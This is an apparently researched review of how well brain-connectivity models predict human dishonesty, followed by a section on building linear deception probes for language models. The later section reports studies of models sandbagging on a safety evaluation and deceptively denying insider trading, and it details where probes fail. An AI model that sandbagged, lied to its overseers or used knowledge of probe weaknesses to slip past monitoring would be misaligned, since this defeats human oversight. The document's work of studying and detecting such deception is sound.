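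Finally, the researchers fitted the model to all the data from the large groups and applied it to an "independent sample" made up of the two small groups, each with nine students. Predicted and actual honesty scores correlated at 0.40 (p < 0.05 in a permutation test). One small group came from a different university and was scanned on a machine that neither training group had used. The other was scanned on the same machine as the first training group. Data from these 18 students had not influenced the choice of regions, connections or weights, but the students did the same cheating task for the same research team.

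The test group in the main analysis had at most 18 members. Its exact size is uncertain because the researchers excluded eight of the 99 participants for not completing every questionnaire, and the thesis doesn't say how many of the eight came from each group. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.73.

When Speer repeated the analysis with all 99 participants, the correlation rose to 0.65. He considers the result robust because the prediction remained significant. But a rise from 0.40 to 0.65 after adding eight people suggests that the correlation depends heavily on a few individuals. He also trained the model on a random three-quarters of the participants from all four groups and tested it on the rest, which gave a correlation of 0.43. This test group was slightly larger, at about 25, but its members came from the same four studies as the training participants.

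These correlations measure whether the model puts people in roughly the right order. Speer also tested how far the brain model's predictions were from the actual scores, and the result just missed significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07 on two measures of error). He points out that he had selected connections for how well they ranked people, which would put the model at a disadvantage on this test. Still, neither his results nor those of Pang and colleagues show that a resting scan can usefully estimate how often someone will cheat.

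The brain regions identified as important changed between versions here too. The 2020 preprint of *Individual differences in (dis)honesty are represented in the brain's functional connectivity* gives a central role to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, which support control, alongside regions for self-reference and reward. The claim of prediction in its abstract is based on leaving out one participant at a time. The data summary for the published version reports a result in an independent sample and highlights only regions for self-reference and reward, namely the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the temporal poles, the posterior cingulate cortex and the caudate.

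The model still included control regions. Of the 12 important connections listed in the thesis, three involve the inferior frontal gyrus or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Speer ranked the connections by shuffling each one's values and measuring how much the correlation in the test group fell. The connection between the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the left temporal pole mattered most. But this ranking also depends on at most 18 people, so the order is weak evidence of the connections' relative importance.

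### A week between the scan and the game

In the studies by Speer and Pang and colleagues, participants did the task soon after the scan. Someone who was tired or anxious that day might have had both unusual connectivity and unusual honesty. A predictor could then work by detecting that temporary state.

Tang and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving a week between the scan and the game. They also computed topological properties, which describe a region's place in the whole network, instead of entering each connection separately. Researchers usually compute these properties by treating regions as points and linking two points if their connection is strong enough. Suppose region A has links to B, C and D, and the only link among those three is between B and C. Region A has a degree of 3, because it has three links. Its clustering coefficient is 1/3, because one of the three possible links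 between its neighbours exists. Two people can have connections of the same average strength but very different values of these measures.

Tang and colleagues then used relevance vector regression to predict how deceptive each participant had been. This method compares a new person's measurements with those of people in the training group and predicts a score from the similarities. It pushes the weights of most people in the training group to zero, so the prediction depends on a few informative cases. The linear version, which Tang and colleagues used, also lets researchers calculate how much each brain measure contributes.

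They report that three networks contributed to the prediction. The first supports executive control and includes the dorsolateral prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex. The second supports thinking about other people's minds and includes the temporal lobe and the temporo-parietal junction. The third consists of two reward regions, the putamen and the thalamus. Of the three designs, this one is the best for showing that connectivity reflects a lasting tendency. However, the abstract doesn't give the number of participants or how accurate the predictions were, so we can't judge from it how strong the effect was.

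Other research suggests that resting connectivity is fairly stable. Speer cites a study in which Finn and colleagues identified individuals in a large group with 94–98% accuracy by comparing their connectivity patterns on different days. But this method uses the whole pattern, so it could succeed even if the few connections that predict cheating varied a good deal from day to day. The study therefore doesn't establish that a person's predicted honesty would stay the same.

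### What the networks might contribute

Researchers explain these predictions by the presumed functions of the brain networks involved, such as representing the self, valuing rewards, exerting control or understanding other people. These explanations need separate evidence, because a predictor can work even if the explanation for it is wrong. Inferring a mental process from the brain region involved is risky because most regions take part in several processes.

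The self-reference explanation starts from the theory that people cheat enough to profit but not so much that they must see themselves as dishonest. Speer suggests that people with stronger connections within the self-reference network, and between it and reward regions, are more inclined to be honest because they focus more on their moral self-image. He notes that in his earlier scans of people playing Spot-the-Difference, activity in similar regions was associated with honesty. But the 40 people in that earlier study were also the first training group in this one, so the two studies are not independent. He also did not directly measure how much participants reflected on themselves.

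Speer chose the regions using maps from previous research, so he did not invent the label after seeing the results. But maps for different processes overlap. Elsewhere in the thesis, he uses a map for understanding other people's minds that also covers the temporal poles and the medial prefrontal cortex. He also cites a meta-analysis that found more activity in the temporal poles in deception experiments with an identifiable victim. The most important connection in his model, between the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the left temporal pole, could therefore reflect understanding others as much as self-image. This is less likely because Spot-the-Difference has no other player, but it is still possible.

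Understanding others is a more natural explanation for the results of Tang and colleagues, because their participants had to judge what another player would believe and accept. One way to test this explanation would be to apply their model, unchanged, to a task with nobody to deceive. If the model predicted cheating just as well there, its success could not depend on how well people understand an opponent.

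A different kind of experiment gives some support to the idea that reward plays a role in dishonesty. Abe and Greene (2014), cited by Speer, found that people whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to anticipated rewards were more dishonest in a separate task. Tang, Speer and Pang all find that reward regions help predict dishonesty, though they emphasise different ones. But a strong resting connection between the caudate and another region doesn't mean that someone cares more about money. To link the two, researchers would need to measure separately how participants respond to rewards.

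The role of control is harder to determine because theories, including two that Speer describes, make opposite predictions. According to the "Will" hypothesis, people are naturally inclined to cheat and need self-control to stay honest. According to the "Grace" hypothesis, they are naturally honest and need self-control to cheat. Speer prefers a combination, in which people use control to override their usual behavior. On this view, control matters only when someone faces a decision, which would explain why it contributes little to predictions from a resting scan.

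Speer's explanation is plausible, but control had a central role in the preprint, and the combined theory could have explained that result too. Pang and colleagues found that people with stronger connections between control and self-reference regions were more dishonest. They suggest that control helps people justify their dishonesty to themselves, but they didn't measure self-justification. If the same connections had been stronger in more honest people, they could have said that control helps people live up to their self-image. To test such an explanation, researchers would need to state in advance which connections should predict more cheating and which should predict less.

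## Whether the brain predictors hold for new people and new tasks

In the resting-scan studies by Pang and colleagues and by Speer, predicted and actual behaviour correlated at about 0.4. Both studies were small, so the true correlations could be much lower or higher.

### The precision of a correlation from 29 people

To put an interval around a correlation r, statisticians convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). Over repeated samples of n people, z follows roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3). For Pang and colleagues' 29 participants, the calculation goes as follows:

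- A correlation of 0.42 gives z ≈ 0.448.
- The standard deviation is 1/√26 ≈ 0.196, so the 95% interval for z is 0.448 ± 1.96 × 0.196, or 0.063 to 0.832.
- Converting back gives correlations from 0.06 to 0.68.

Resting connectivity could therefore account for anywhere from less than 1% to nearly half of the variance in dishonesty. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent data and the 29 predictions came from overlapping groups.

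By the same approach, a study needs ((1.96 + 0.84)/z)² + 3 people to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, where z is the Fisher transform of the true correlation. That is about 47 people for a true correlation of 0.4 and 194 for 0.2. With 29 people and a true correlation of 0.2, the chance would be about 18%.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 29 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.2 and researchers mostly published significant results, we would expect published correlations of around 0.4. Speer's test group has the same problem. His correlation was 0.40, which is about the minimum needed to pass even a one-sided test with 18 people.

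### How many people these studies need

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used three large collections of brain scans to see how reproducibility depends on sample size. They looked at single brain measures and at multivariate models, which combine many measures as CPM does. When they fitted a multivariate model to one sample and applied it to another, the correlation fell by 0.29 on average. Some of this drop remained even with about 2,000 people.

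Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the fall came mainly from Marek and colleagues calculating the first correlation in the same people they had used to fit the model. Spisak and colleagues repeated the analysis with 1,003 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a large public dataset. Without cross-validation, the models reached a correlation of about 0.5 even when the researchers had shuffled the outcomes, leaving nothing to predict. Cross-validated estimates were not inflated on average at any sample size, although they varied a lot between small samples.

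Spisak and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need for 80% power and an 80% chance of replication. With a well-chosen model, 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six outcomes they tried. With the model that Marek and colleagues used, that many people were enough for only three. In a 2022 commentary, Rosenberg and Finn also argued that researchers can establish robust links between brain and behaviour without thousands of people.

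Pang and Speer both used cross-validation or a separate test group, so the 0.29 fall is not a fair estimate of how much their correlations would shrink. But the more optimistic sample sizes may not apply to dishonesty either. The six outcomes were age and five cognitive measures, which connectivity predicted with an average correlation of only about 0.2. The outcome that did worst, an inhibition test with known low reliability, did not reach 80% power even with 500 people. If dishonesty is about as predictable as the average outcome in that dataset, testing a finished predictor would take around 194 people. Pang and colleagues describe their small sample as their most important limitation and, citing an early version of Marek's work, put the requirement at about 200 people.

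More participants won't help much if the measurements are poor. Winkler, Pine and Linke (2022) argue that with unreliable measures, a larger sample only guarantees that negligible effects will be statistically significant. Spisak and colleagues calculate that replicating a model that explains 1% of the variance would take 801 people. Such a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.1 with the actual outcomes, so it would pick the more dishonest of two people about 53% of the time.

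Small samples can be enough for detecting a person's current state. Spisak and colleagues cite a brain predictor of pain that Wager and other researchers had trained on only 20 people, and that worked well in more than 600 others from 20 separate studies. It tracks pain from moment to moment, so each participant supplies many contrasting examples. A predictor of who lies more gets only one outcome per person. Twenty people might therefore be enough to train a predictor that detects when someone is lying, but far too few to train one that predicts who lies more.

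### How cross-validation can give inflated results

Cross-validation works only if the people in the test set have had no influence on the predictor. Leakage occurs when information about them gets into the fitting. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) introduced several kinds of leakage on purpose and measured the effect. They used resting scans from four large datasets to predict attention problems, age and scores on a reasoning test of visual puzzles.

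The table shows results for one dataset of 424 to 605 young people, depending on the outcome. The top row gives the correlation from a correct analysis, and the other rows show how much each error changed it.

| Analysis | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Selecting connections on the whole sample | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Entering 20% of participants twice | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
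| Putting relatives in both training and test sets | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusting for background variables on the whole sample | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Selecting connections on the whole sample inflated accuracy more than any other mistake, especially where connectivity predicted least. Connectivity had no real ability to predict attention problems, but this mistake produced a correlation of 0.48. Across all four datasets, it raised the correlation by 0.03 to 0.52. CPM was less vulnerable than the study's main method, with changes between −0.04 and 0.39. The mistake also changed which connections appeared important, so it can mislead researchers about the brain as well as about accuracy.

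Relatives mattered little. Even in a sample of only twins, the correlations rose by just 0.02 to 0.04. This is even less of a concern for studies of dishonesty that recruit unrelated students. But all these figures are averages over large samples. When Rosenblatt and colleagues drew groups of 100 people, splitting up relatives changed the correlation for reasoning in one dataset by between −0.34 and +0.25 in a single run. Results would presumably vary even more in groups of 29.

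Pang and colleagues selected connections afresh each time they left someone out, so this form of leakage does not affect their correlation of 0.421. In an earlier scanner study of the Spot-the-Difference task, Speer and colleagues split 40 participants at the median into cheaters and honest people. They then classified each person from the connectivity between self-reference regions during decisions, and got 71% right in cross-validation. But they had chosen those regions partly because activity there correlated with cheating across all 40 people, including those they later used for testing. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe this kind of procedure as one of the subtler forms of leakage. It may have inflated the accuracy only slightly, because Speer and colleagues selected the regions for their activity but classified people by connectivity. Even without leakage, though, an accuracy of 71%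 with 40 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Head motion can make a predictor seem more accurate than it is, and cross-validation cannot detect the problem. Movement distorts connectivity measurements in similar ways in different people. If restless people both move more in the scanner and cheat more, a predictor could identify cheaters by their movement. It would do so just as well in the test group, since restless people there would also move more. This is plausible because Speer and colleagues report that cheating in their task was strongly correlated with personality traits related to impulsivity. Pang and colleagues statistically removed estimated movement from the scans they kept, but such corrections are imperfect. Testing how well movement alone predicts dishonesty would be a stronger check.

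Researchers also choose how to divide the brain, which connections to allow, which threshold to use and which regression to fit. If a team tried 20 unrelated analyses on data with no real effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The analyses a team would actually try overlap, so the chance is lower, but a permutation test on the final analysis doesn't correct for the others. The published study by Pang and colleagues uses a different set of connections from the preprint, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that they picked the version with the better result. If researchers published an analysis plan before looking at the data, readers could check whether the analysis was chosen for its result.

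Accuracy can drop at a new site even when the evaluation is careful. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, a 2026 paper on identifying autism from brain scans, describes a challenge in which the organisers kept the test data hidden from the competitors. The best entries reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on the hidden data, but only 0.72 on data from an additional site.

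### Why the strongest correlations are not predictions

Pang and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 by testing the connections between each of four chosen brain regions and 47,355 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain. About 189 of these 189,420 tests would pass the threshold by chance alone. To guard against this, the researchers counted only clusters of at least 64 voxels, since chance results are less likely to form clusters that large.

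The cluster rule makes it more likely that some relationship exists, but it doesn't correct the exaggerated strength. If the true correlation were 0.4, about 11% of samples of 29 people would produce a correlation above the 0.58 needed to pass, and the correlations that passed would average about 0.64. If the true correlation were 0.2, about 1% would pass, with an average of about 0.62. We can therefore infer very little about the true correlation from an observed one of 0.61 to 0.76 that was selected this way. To turn these results into predictions, the researchers would have to find the clusters in one group of people and measure the correlations in another.

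### Disagreement about the direction of the effect

Pang and colleagues also ran an analysis that tested far fewer connections. They averaged the signal across each of four whole networks (self-reference, control, reward and morality), which left six pairs to test. People with a stronger connection between the self-reference and control networks tended to be more dishonest (a correlation of 0.49), as did people with a stronger connection between the self-reference and morality networks (0.51).

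Other teams have linked similar connections to honesty. Two studies in the table measured connectivity during a task. In one of them, *Common and distinct neural correlates of self-serving and prosocial dishonesty*, Pornpattananangkul, Zhen and Yu (2018) scanned 31 people who could lie to earn money for themselves or for someone else.

| Study | When scanned | Stronger connection | Associated with |
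|---|---|---|---|
| Speer's resting-scan study | At rest | Self-reference regions with reward and control regions | Honesty |
| Yin and colleagues (2021) | At rest | Medial prefrontal cortex with two reward regions | Honesty |
| Pang and colleagues | At rest | Self-reference network with control, reward and morality networks | Dishonesty |
| Speer and colleagues | During honest decisions | Self-reference regions with each other | Honesty |
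| Pornpattananangkul and colleagues | During decisions | Ventromedial with dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Dishonesty |

The clearest conflict is between Pang and Yin, who both studied connections between reward regions and the medial prefrontal cortex in people at rest but found opposite relationships with dishonesty. If both results are real, a predictor from one study would rank people in the other the wrong way round.

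Pang and colleagues suggest that differences between tasks can explain some of their disagreements with earlier work. Their participants could not lie in private, which may have made them think more about their self-image and reputation, whereas Speer's participants believed that nobody knew when they were cheating. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (2023) provides some evidence that this difference matters. It compared selfish lies with truths that benefited someone else. The anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex were more strongly coupled during the lies when participants' reputations were at risk, and during the truths when they were not.

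But a concern for reputation doesn't obviously explain the reversal that Pang and colleagues found. If being observed makes people think about themselves more, the self-image theory implies that strong self-reference connections should predict honesty even better. Pang and colleagues propose that these connections help people justify their lies to themselves, but this hasn't been tested.

The presence of a victim is a neater explanation, at least for the control regions. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, Abe's commentary on Speer and colleagues' study, cites a meta-analysis in which Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are intuitively dishonest only when their lies harm no particular person. Speer's Spot-the-Difference task has no such victim, so people would need control to stay honest. Pang's participants thought that another player might lose out, so they would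 need control to lie. This would explain why stronger connections with control regions went with honesty in Speer's task and dishonesty in Pang's.

Lies that have a victim also involve other brain regions. *Contribution of self- and other-regarding motives to (dis)honesty* (2020) reports that the right temporo-parietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, responded to the receiver's loss in participants who cared more about it. But two other results are hard to explain by whether there was a victim. In the study by Pornpattananangkul and colleagues, some lies earned money for another person, and participants who were more dishonest overall still had stronger connections between valuation and control regions. In Speer and colleagues' scanner study, which had no victim, control seemed to work both for and against honesty.

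That study offers a different way of reconciling the findings. Speer and colleagues modelled each decision to cheat using activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, how much the person cheated overall, and the interaction between the two. The coefficient for activity was 0.42 and the interaction was −0.38. If they measured cheating in standard deviations from the average, as their plot suggests, the effect of activity on someone c standard deviations above average is 0.42 − 0.38c. The effect is positive for most people and becomes negative at about c = 1.1, which corresponds to cheating on roughly 55% of opportunities. More activity therefore went with cheating in fairly honest people and with honesty in the heaviest cheaters. Speer, Smidts and Boksem concluded in a follow-up, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (2021), that the brain overrides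 a habit of honesty differently from a habit of cheating.

If the same reversal applied to resting connections, studies could disagree just because one group cheated more than the other. Pang's participants did lie more than those in Speer's resting-scan study, who cheated on 37% of their opportunities on average. Pang's participants sent false answers on 30% of all trials. If nearly all of those lies came on trials where lying paid, they lied on about 60% of such trials.

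But this explanation predicts that greater control would go with honesty among Pang's frequent liars and with cheating among Speer's more honest group, and both studies reported the opposite. The theory could still be true of single decisions, because brain activity during a choice is different from the strength of a connection at rest, and a relationship within people need not hold between them.

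Culture may also matter, since Pang and colleagues recruited students in China, while Speer's team works in the Netherlands. Spisak and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which predictions of behaviour from resting connectivity failed to carry over between ethnic groups. However, the Chinese and Dutch studies also used different tasks, so researchers would need to run both tasks in both countries to separate the effect of culture from that of the task.

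Finally, the disagreement may come from chance or from how the researchers processed the scans. If a connection had a true correlation of 0.1 with honesty, a study of 29 people would find a significant relationship about 8% of the time, and about one in twelve of those results would have the wrong sign. A reversal is therefore unlikely for any one connection, but more likely to turn up somewhere among the many connections these teams examined.

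Oddly, every relationship that Pang and colleagues report is positive. More dishonest people had stronger connections from all four regions and between several pairs of networks. Drowsiness, breathing and leftover head motion can make signals rise and fall together across the whole brain. Some researchers, including Rosenblatt and colleagues, reduce such effects by removing the average signal of the whole brain. Pang and colleagues removed the average signals from white matter and cerebrospinal fluid but do not mention removing the whole-brain average. Removing it can itself create negative correlations, but repeating the analysis with and without this step would show whether the result depends on it.

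I find none of these explanations convincing enough to settle the question. 

The victim explanation would be the easiest to test. The same people could play two versions of one task, but their lies would cost another player money in only one. If the explanation is right, stronger connections with control regions should predict more lying in the version with a victim and less in the other. Even then, the explanation would not account for the conflicting results on reward regions.

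### Predicting dishonesty from a different task

A measure of deceptive propensity should predict dishonesty in more than one situation. Abe and Greene (2014) measured brain activity and dishonesty in separate tasks. In the first, participants in a scanner could earn money honestly, and the researchers measured how strongly the nucleus accumbens, a reward region, responded to the prospect of a reward. In the second, participants predicted computerised coin flips, and on some trials they were paid according to their own report of whether they had been right. The researchers treated improbably high reported accuracy as a sign of lying.

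The response to honest rewards accounted for about 25% of the variance in dishonesty, a correlation of 0.5. This measure is independent of behaviour in the sense used here, because nobody was lying or doing the coin-flip task when the researchers took it. But the 25% figure describes how well the measure fits the people studied, not how well it predicts dishonesty in new people. The two tasks also came one after the other and both paid money, so someone who was especially keen to earn that day might have responded more strongly to rewards in one and been more dishonest in the other.

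Speer and colleagues' scanner study partly tests Abe and Greene's finding. Each trial began with a screen showing how much the participant could earn, before there was any opportunity to cheat. Activity in the nucleus accumbens at this point did not predict how much people cheated (p = 0.54), but activity while they were deciding what to report did. The earlier measurement is closer to Abe and Greene's, so the lack of a clear effect there counts somewhat against their finding. However, the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −37 to 19, which just includes the effect of 18 that the researchers found during the decision.

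In *Behavioral dishonesty in multiscenes*, Guo and Yin (2024) measured participants' dishonesty across several tasks and scanned their brains as they watched videos of other people behaving honestly or dishonestly. They compared seven types of data in three brain networks. Connectivity within a network chosen on theoretical grounds, measured during the videos, best predicted dishonesty across the tasks. The most informative regions were the anterior insula, the striatum (part of the reward system) and the midline regions associated with self-reference.

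Combining several tasks is an improvement because it reduces the influence of any one task's rules or victim. Watching a video might also work better than resting, since it gives everyone the same moral situation, whereas people at rest may be thinking about anything. But seven types of data in three networks make 21 combinations, and the best of 21 will look better than it is. If all of them were useless and unrelated, the best would have an expected correlation of about 0.27 in a sample of 50 people. The real combinations overlap, which reduces the problem, but the best one still needs testing on a new group. Predicting a combined score also doesn't show whether a predictor fitted on one task would work on another. To find out, researchers would have to leave out a whole task, as well as some of the people, when fitting the predictor.

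### Validation by other teams

The regions that Guo and Yin identified overlap with those in Speer's predictor, particularly the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. Both teams used theory to decide which regions to include, which weakens the support this overlap provides. The overlap also doesn't show that the same connections predict dishonesty in the same direction.

As of 2026, no other team appears to have published a test of Speer's or Pang's finished predictor on its own participants. Pang and colleagues have released their code but withheld their data for privacy reasons, so others cannot refit the model from the original scans. An outside team would need the exact weights and the same scan-processing method. If the true correlation is 0.2, it would also need about 194 new participants, more than six times as many as Pang and colleagues analysed.

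## How a deception probe for a language model is built

Researchers build a deception probe much as they build a brain predictor. They collect labelled examples, choose which measurements to use and fit a weight to each. Each layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, about a quarter of the number of connections in each of Pang and colleagues' scans. Examples are also much faster to collect, because a model can write hundreds of responses in the time it takes to scan one person.

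### Early probes for truth

The method comes from attempts to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did this without any labels. They answered each yes-no question both ways, so that one of the two answers had to be right, and recorded the activations for each. They then fitted a probe that gives the two answers probabilities p(yes) and p(no) of being true, by minimising

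[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The squared difference pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The minimum pushes the smaller one towards zero, so the probe can't just output 0.5 for everything.

The probe got 71.2% of questions right on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, so it could detect correct answers that the model did not give.

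As *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed two language models true and false statements, then used the true/false labels to train a small neural network to classify the models' activations. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth. Later in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the network failed on statements containing the word "not".

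A probe can fail in this way if it has learned something that only correlates with truth in its training data. For example, a model may represent how strongly it associates Paris with France. That association is strong both in "Paris is in France", which is true, and in "Paris is not in France", which is false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that linear probes trained on statements together with their negations did better on other negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a probe trained this way on one topic can also work on others.

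### Truth and deception

Marks and Tegmark limit their claims to factual truth. They explicitly exclude deception and false answers that a model gives on request. Even a perfect truth probe would flag honest mistakes and miss deception that uses only true statements.

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues came closer to measuring deception by varying the instructions instead of the statements. They gave a model true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data, with instructions to be either honest or dishonest. The direction they extracted from the model's activations distinguished the two conditions in over 90% of new examples.

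Because the statements were true in both conditions, a probe trained this way can't distinguish the conditions by whether a statement is true. But it might detect the instruction itself, because activations can retain information about a word like "dishonest" from earlier in the text, even if the model has no plan to mislead anyone.

### Collecting the examples

Researchers now call this kind of training data instruction pairs. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build them:

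1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Write two prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person.
3. Insert the statement after each prompt as if the model had written it.
4. Record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens of the statement.
5. Train the probe to tell which prompt came first.

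Step 4 is needed because some statements in the training data are false. If the probe's input ends at "The blue whale is the", the probe can't detect whether the next word will be "largest" or "smallest".

These responses are off-policy because the model did not write them. The alternative is to have the model write the responses itself. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, then used another model to remove arguments that did not follow the instructions.

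On-policy responses are closer to what a probe would monitor in use, but the honest and deceptive ones may also differ in length or wording. Researchers can check how well a classifier separates them using the words alone. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a probe on a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.999, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.56, so wording explains little of that probe's success.

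### Choosing layers and tokens

Deception is usually easiest to detect from the middle layers. Boxo and colleagues found that probe accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried every fifth layer of Llama 3.3 70B and chose layer 33 of 80, less than halfway through. Hollinsworth and colleagues fit separate probes at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through, to avoid relying on a single layer.

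The best layer also depends on the kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* compared layers 20% and 66% of the way through a Mistral model. Moving to the deeper layer raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 in the convincing game but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on the harm-pressure choice questions. Picking the layer that does best on the test data would inflate the result, just as selecting connections on the whole sample does in brain studies.

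To decide which tokens to probe, Marks and Tegmark tested where a model stores the truth of a statement. They gave it a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE. They replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The answer changed most when they replaced activations at the city name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, or at the last tokens before the verdict. They trained their probes on the full stop because by that point the model has processed the whole statement but has not yet begun to answer.

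For longer responses, researchers often average the activations over all the tokens. With a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. Averaging can hide a short lie in a long response. If ten tokens of a 100-token response score 3 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.3, so the response would look less deceptive than an honest one that scores 0.5 throughout.

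Researchers disagree on whether to average activations across tokens. Ying and colleagues got their best results from averaging, whereas Boxo and colleagues, who read only the final token, found that averaging made their probes worse. A third option is to read the activations after the response ends. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the model's reply and reads the activations there. This probe separated deceptive responses from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

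### Fitting the weights

If h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the averaged activation vector, a linear probe gives the response the score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The most common way to choose them is logistic regression, which minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training examples. Here y is +1 for a deceptive response and −1 for an honest one. A deceptive response with a score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the total before averaging, and one with a score of −3 adds about 3.05, so the procedure concentrates on responses that it gets badly wrong.

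A probe with 8,192 weights can almost always separate 400 examples into the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on new examples, as in the brain studies.

A simpler method is to subtract the average activations of the honest responses from those of the deceptive ones and use the result as the weights. The two methods can give quite different weights. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers. Deception adds 2 to only the first number, while formal language adds 4 to both.

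| Response | Activations | Score from difference in means | Score from logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, casual | (−2, −2) | −4 | 0 |
| Honest, formal | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Deceptive, casual | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| Deceptive, formal | (4, 2) | 8 | 2 |

The honest responses average (0, 0) and the deceptive ones (2, 0), so the difference in means gives weights of 2 and 0. This probe ranks the formal honest response above the casual deceptive one, and its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression with little or no penalty gives weights in the ratio 1 to −1. These weights cancel the effect of formality and separate the honest and deceptive responses perfectly. The table leaves out the constant b.

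But the logistic regression weights are a misleading description of deception. The second number gets as much weight as the first, although deception doesn't affect it. The weights in a brain predictor can mislead in the same way, since a connection may get a large weight only because it helps to cancel noise.

Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference in means for this reason. They found that the two methods were about equally accurate in larger models. They also showed that the difference in means, multiplied by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, gives the same direction as logistic regression if there is unlimited data and both groups are equally spread out. The covariance matrix describes how the numbers vary together.

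### Setting a threshold

To flag individual responses, researchers must choose a cut-off. *Beyond Liars' Bench* flags any response to which the probe gives at least a 50% probability of deception. This cut-off is simple, but its false-alarm rate can be very different on text unlike the training data.

Another method is to run the probe on ordinary conversations, in which the model has no reason to deceive, and pick the cut-off that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 conversations, the cut-off falls just below the ten highest scores. Because this estimate rests on only ten flagged conversations, the true false-positive rate on similar conversations could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The rate could be higher still for honest responses in situations where the model has a reason to deceive, since such responses may resemble deceptive ones more than ordinary conversations do.

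### Detecting strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) combined these steps in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two separate datasets, one of instruction pairs based on those of Zou and colleagues and one of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes could detect deception in responses the model wrote itself, including sandbagging on a safety evaluation and denials of insider trading.

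The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test set. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. These results are impressive because the instruction pairs contain only simple facts and nothing about trading or evaluations.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their probes are not yet good enough to be a robust defence against deception. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses, that it had learned some spurious correlations, and that combining the scores of individual tokens introduced errors. In later work, Parrack and colleagues found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

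Natarajan and colleagues give an example from their tests on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but a probe trained with the original pair of prompts flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may be reacting to a truthful answer in a role that calls for a lie.

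The same recipe also did much worse on the smaller model. On a sandbagging dataset, the probe had an AUROC of 0.518, little better than guessing. So the high scores on Llama 3.3 70B don't show that the recipe will work on every model.

### The choice of instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens to find out which choices matter most. They tested each probe on 150 responses from three datasets not used for training. They used analysis of variance to work out how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

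| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Facts used as responses | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

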